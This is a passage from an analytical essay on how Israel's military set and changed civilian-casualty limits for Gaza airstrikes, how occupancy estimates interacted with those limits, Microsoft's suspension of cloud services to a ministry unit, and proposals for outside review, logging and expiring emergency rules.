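Changing some of these values can have the same effect as changing others. In the following invented example, a junior operative lives in each of ten houses, and all the civilians who live with him are at home. "Yes" means that a mid-ranking officer could approve the strike without asking a superior. In the last column, the officer assumes that half of the residents have left, and the resulting estimate is in brackets. Some estimates include half a person. One of Abraham's sources told +972 Magazine that the military's calculation also produced fractions.

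| House | Civilians inside | Limit of 5, everyone counted | Limit of 20, everyone counted | Limit of 5, half counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes (1.5) |
| B | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes (2) |
| C | 6 | No | Yes | Yes (3) |
| D | 7 | No | Yes | Yes (3.5) |
| E | 8 | No | Yes | Yes (4) |
| F | 9 | No | Yes | Yes (4.5) |
| G | 10 | No | Yes | Yes (5) |
| H | 14 | No | Yes | No (7) |
| I | 18 | No | Yes | No (9) |
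| J | 30 | No | No | No (15) |
| **Houses that pass** | | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| **Civilians in those houses** | 109 in all ten | 7 | 79 | 47 |

Raising the limit from 5 to 20 lets seven more houses pass. Halving the assumed occupancy lets five more pass, even though the stated limit is still 5. The files for the seven houses that pass after the halving list 23.5 civilians in total, but 47 are inside. Anyone who checked the files against the limit would conclude that the officers had always obeyed it.

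The largest household that can pass depends on both numbers:

*Largest household that passes = limit ÷ share of residents assumed to be at home*

With a limit of 5, a house can pass with up to 5 residents if everyone is assumed to be at home, 10 if half are, and 20 if a quarter are. Assuming a quarter are at home therefore passes the same nine houses as a limit of 20 with everyone at home.

The order of 5 November 2023 halved the limit for many strikes on low-ranking militants, from 20 to 10. Suppose that over the same weeks the military's estimate of how many people remained in a neighbourhood also halved, from 50 percent to 25. The largest household that fell within the limit would have been 40 people both before the order (20 ÷ 0.5) and after it (10 ÷ 0.25). If the residents really had left, this would not be a problem, because fewer people would die. But if they had moved into the house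 next door, or only their phones had gone dead, the lower limit would have protected nobody in those houses.

This can happen without bad faith. No report says that officers lowered the occupancy estimate to get strikes approved, and the Times' account suggests they used the formula because they were short of time.

The public also knew only part of the method at first. In October 2023 the New York Times described a military base in southern Israel where staff tracked phones to estimate how many people had left northern Gaza. Their map showed crowded areas in red and emptier ones in green and yellow. A brigadier general conceded that the system was not perfect, as +972 Magazine recounts. Soldiers explained only later that officers applied a similar estimate to individual homes.

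### A limit that follows policy

One reading of this history is that a limit its user can raise only reflects what the user has already decided to do. The timing fits this reading, since commanders raised the casualty threshold within hours of deciding to hit many more targets and dropped the daily cap after two days. When a limit of five hindered B.'s team, somebody raised it again.

Some of the soldiers saw it this way too. "There were regulations, but they were just very lenient," the officer E. told +972 Magazine. D. said that every target was officially connected to Hamas, but that "when the policy is so permissive, it loses all meaning".

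The directors of *NAZA* go further, writing in +972 Magazine that intelligence staff knew the large approvals had no connection to targets of significant military value and took part "with virtually no acts of refusal or resistance". This is the directors' summary of 24 interviews. It also concerns whether soldiers disobeyed, which is separate from whether the threshold stopped strikes, because an officer who cancels a strike when the estimate is too high is following the rules.

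This reading wrongly treats the military as a single user. The high command could change the casualty limit, but an officer reviewing a target file could not, so for him it was as fixed as a legal limit until a new order came.

### Strikes that the limit stopped

There is some evidence that the threshold did restrain officers below the high command, above all B.'s complaint about the limit of five. The Jerusalem Post points out that the Lavender investigation also mentions strikes on suspected junior operatives that never went ahead, though some of those didn't happen because the military wanted to save precision bombs.

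The air force could replace a blocked strike with another, however. C. told +972 Magazine that if an attack fell through, "you immediately move on to the next target", because another 36,000 were waiting. Suppose that only two houses in ten passed, as at the limit of 5 in the invented example. A list of 36,000 names would still allow 7,200 strikes, enough for almost 17 days at the early average of 429 targets a day. Under a lower limit, the air force would have bombed houses with fewer people in them, which would have saved many lives, but it could have kept bombing at the same pace for weeks.

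Commanders also lowered the limit later. If the limit merely reflected a permissive policy, it would have fallen only if that policy had changed. The policy probably had changed, since by November 2023 American pressure and the need to save bombs both favoured restraint. The military gave up less by tightening the limit then than it would have in October.

Tightening the limit also took much longer than loosening it. The high command raised the limit to 20 in about seven hours, but took 29 days to halve it for one class of target and about 16 weeks to extend the lower figure to most others.

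On this evidence, the threshold restrained mid-ranking officers to some degree but hardly restrained the high command. A more exact assessment would require knowing how many strikes officers dropped or referred to a superior because the casualty estimate was too high, and how many of the referred strikes the superior refused.

### What writing the number down achieved

A limit that restrains nobody can still be useful if outsiders can learn the policy from it. Anyone can compare the limit of 20 civilian deaths with the figures for earlier wars or with American practice, and a lawyer can ask what advantage would justify that many. Nobody outside the military can judge the score cutoff this way, because they don't know whether it was 90 or 60. Witnesses can also confirm what a written order said, as officers did for the Times, more easily than an unwritten understanding that the army should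 be less strict.

The challenge came late, though. The public first learned of the limits for junior operatives almost six months after the order was issued, and of the order itself after nearly 15 months.

Many people inside the military could see the number from the start. By A.'s account, the lawyers knew it and approved it. Knowing the number is of little use to a soldier who has nobody to object to. There have also been few consequences inside the military so far. In December 2024 the Times knew of only two officers dismissed over the air campaign, both for a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers. Nobody had faced charges. Almost two years later, Ben Kimon (2026), in *‘The film distorts reality’*, reported that the military's legal chief, Major General Itai Ofir, called the allegations in *NAZA* disconnected from reality and described ongoing investigations into the war.

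A number can also make a policy easier for soldiers to accept. According to The National's review of the film, soldiers who spoke of "15 Naza" never used words such as "women and children". The witness who called 20 a benchmark may have meant that the maximum had become a normal result, which is similar to Schmitt's worry about the daily cap. The written number was useful mainly to people outside the military, who did not have it until the deadliest months were over.

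### A limit that Microsoft held

Microsoft, which sells software, cloud storage and AI services to Israel's defence ministry, set one limit that neither the ministry nor the Israeli military could change. Its terms of service forbid customers to use these products for the mass surveillance of civilians.

For a long time Microsoft saw no breach. In May 2025 it said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). It also said it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on a government cloud run by other companies. On 6 August the Guardian reported that a military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft then hired a law firm to investigate.

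Fifty days after the article, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of the ministry. The investigators had read Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and emails, but none of the ministry's files. They found evidence supporting parts of the article, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith did not name the unit, but the Guardian's sources identified it as Unit 8200, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

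The decision covered specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reports that the military could cross-check intelligence compiled on Azure with its own AI targeting systems. Microsoft therefore withdrew storage and processing for data that might help to select targets. It had no control over Lavender, the Gospel, the casualty threshold or the approval of strikes, and its statements mention none of them. It acted because of surveillance, nearly two years after the order of 7 October.

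Most of the business relationship continued. Smith said the decision did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel. Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, says the company still provides the ministry with software, cloud services and AI services such as translation. The National (2026) reported that Microsoft published it in early June 2026, along with plans for stricter checks before signing contracts related to national security.

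The data also seems to have survived. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* cites the Guardian's report that the unit had kept up to 8,000 terabytes in the Netherlands and hurriedly moved it after the August article. Sources said the data might be going to Amazon's cloud service, but neither Amazon nor the military replied to requests for comment.

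An article on Lawfare, an American national security law website, says the decision shows that private companies may hold "kill switches" over state surveillance programmes. A company can shut off its own service, but a customer that has a copy of its data and another supplier can start again. A shutoff therefore works well only where the customer has no alternative or where several suppliers apply the same rule.

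Microsoft could also relax its own practice. In the weeks after 7 October, it gave the Israeli government limited emergency support beyond its standard contracts to help rescue hostages. Microsoft says it considered each request individually, approving some and refusing others. The Israeli high command, by contrast, raised the civilian casualty limit for a whole class of strikes at once.

### Design choices that the case supports

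The reports show what happened without certain safeguards, but not whether those safeguards would have worked, because only the daily cap was tried, and it was in force for only two days.

The argument for having a separate authority approve changes to such limits is fairly strong. Lawyers and senior officers took part in the reported process, but they belonged to the same military, which was under great pressure to strike back. The lawyers who, by A.'s account, approved the limit belong to the legal corps that Ofir now heads. Investigators from that corps who examine a strike within the limit may have to judge their colleagues' advice.

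Besides independence, an outside authority would need both information and the power to act on it. In this case, American special operations officers could see that the occupancy model was badly wrong, but they could only warn the Israelis. Microsoft could cut off a service, but it could not see what the unit was storing until journalists reported it. An outside authority would also have to control the assumptions behind the estimate. If it fixed the limit at 5 but left the occupancy figure to the air force, officers could still bomb house G in the invented example, with ten civilians inside.

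Logs would have helped to track the values that left no public trace. A useful log would record every change to the score cutoff, the required checks, the occupancy formula and the casualty limit, along with who made it, when and why. It would also record the casualty estimate for each strike and a later count of the dead. The military rarely made such counts, so most of those entries would have been blank in 2023.

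Someone outside the military would have to read the log, because a log kept and read only by the people it describes would just have left more documents for the Times to look for. A judge or a parliamentary committee could examine it in secret during a war, and the military could publish the old values afterwards.

A cap on total civilian casualties would fill the gap left by a limit per strike, but it would depend on the same estimates. Suppose the ten invented houses had a combined cap of 20 civilians, and officers started with the smallest. With everyone counted, they could bomb houses A to D, where 20 people live. With only half counted, they could bomb houses A to F, where 37 people live. A cap on the number of strikes, or on strikes against occupied homes, would be harder to stretch this way, because counting bombed houses doesn't require a formula. But it would treat a house with three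 civilians the same as one with 30, so it would have to accompany a limit per strike.

The best argument for automatic expiry is that an order issued in the emergency of 7 October stayed in force for four weeks. If the order had lapsed every seven days, the high command would have had to renew it on 14, 21 and 28 October and on 4 November, and each time somebody would have had to sign a document saying that the emergency continued. The generals might well have signed all four, and renewal might have become routine. Renewal would be harder if somebody other than the generals also had to agree.

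Only changes that loosen a rule should expire. The daily cap was also a wartime change, and it protected civilians. A rule that ended every emergency measure after a few days would have removed it too.

### The objection to fixed limits

Commanders have a good reason to want limits they can change. Israel used its earlier limits in short campaigns in which it did not try to destroy Hamas. On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters were killing people inside Israel, and a commander could have been directing them from a house with six civilians in it. Nobody who set a limit in 2021 could have weighed that case, and a rigid limit of five would have forbidden a strike on him even if killing him would have saved far more than six people.

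A fixed limit can also be too high from the start. If a government had written a limit of 20 into law before the war, intending it for the worst emergency, officers could have relied on it in every smaller operation afterwards, and lowering it would have required new legislation. Making the daily cap of 500 permanent would have achieved little because the cap was loose.

Fixing the casualty limit may also put pressure on the other values in the calculation. Officers who cannot raise the limit but must still produce targets have a reason to accept a low estimate of how many people are in a building, or to split one large strike into several small ones. There is no evidence that Israeli officers did this deliberately, and with a limit of 20 they seldom needed to.

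Most of these objections apply to a limit that nobody can change. They are weaker if a commander can raise the limit with someone else's agreement, particularly if any commander may lower it at once. Israeli officers could already ask a superior to approve an exceptional strike, so the military did not need to raise the general limit to allow such strikes. The order of 7 October meant that mid-ranking officers no longer had to ask for that approval.

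Asking a more senior officer takes time, and Wald and Corn argue that generals could not have decided every urgent strike in a war of this size. But the workload may have been manageable. If a more senior officer had spent ten minutes on each of the 429 targets a day, the reviews would have taken about 72 hours of work, or nine officers working eight hours each. Many of those targets would not have needed review, because few or no civilians were nearby. Strikes in support of troops under fire would have needed a faster procedure. A man asleep at home with his family was a less urgent target, and the soldiers said the air force often took hours to bomb his house anyway.
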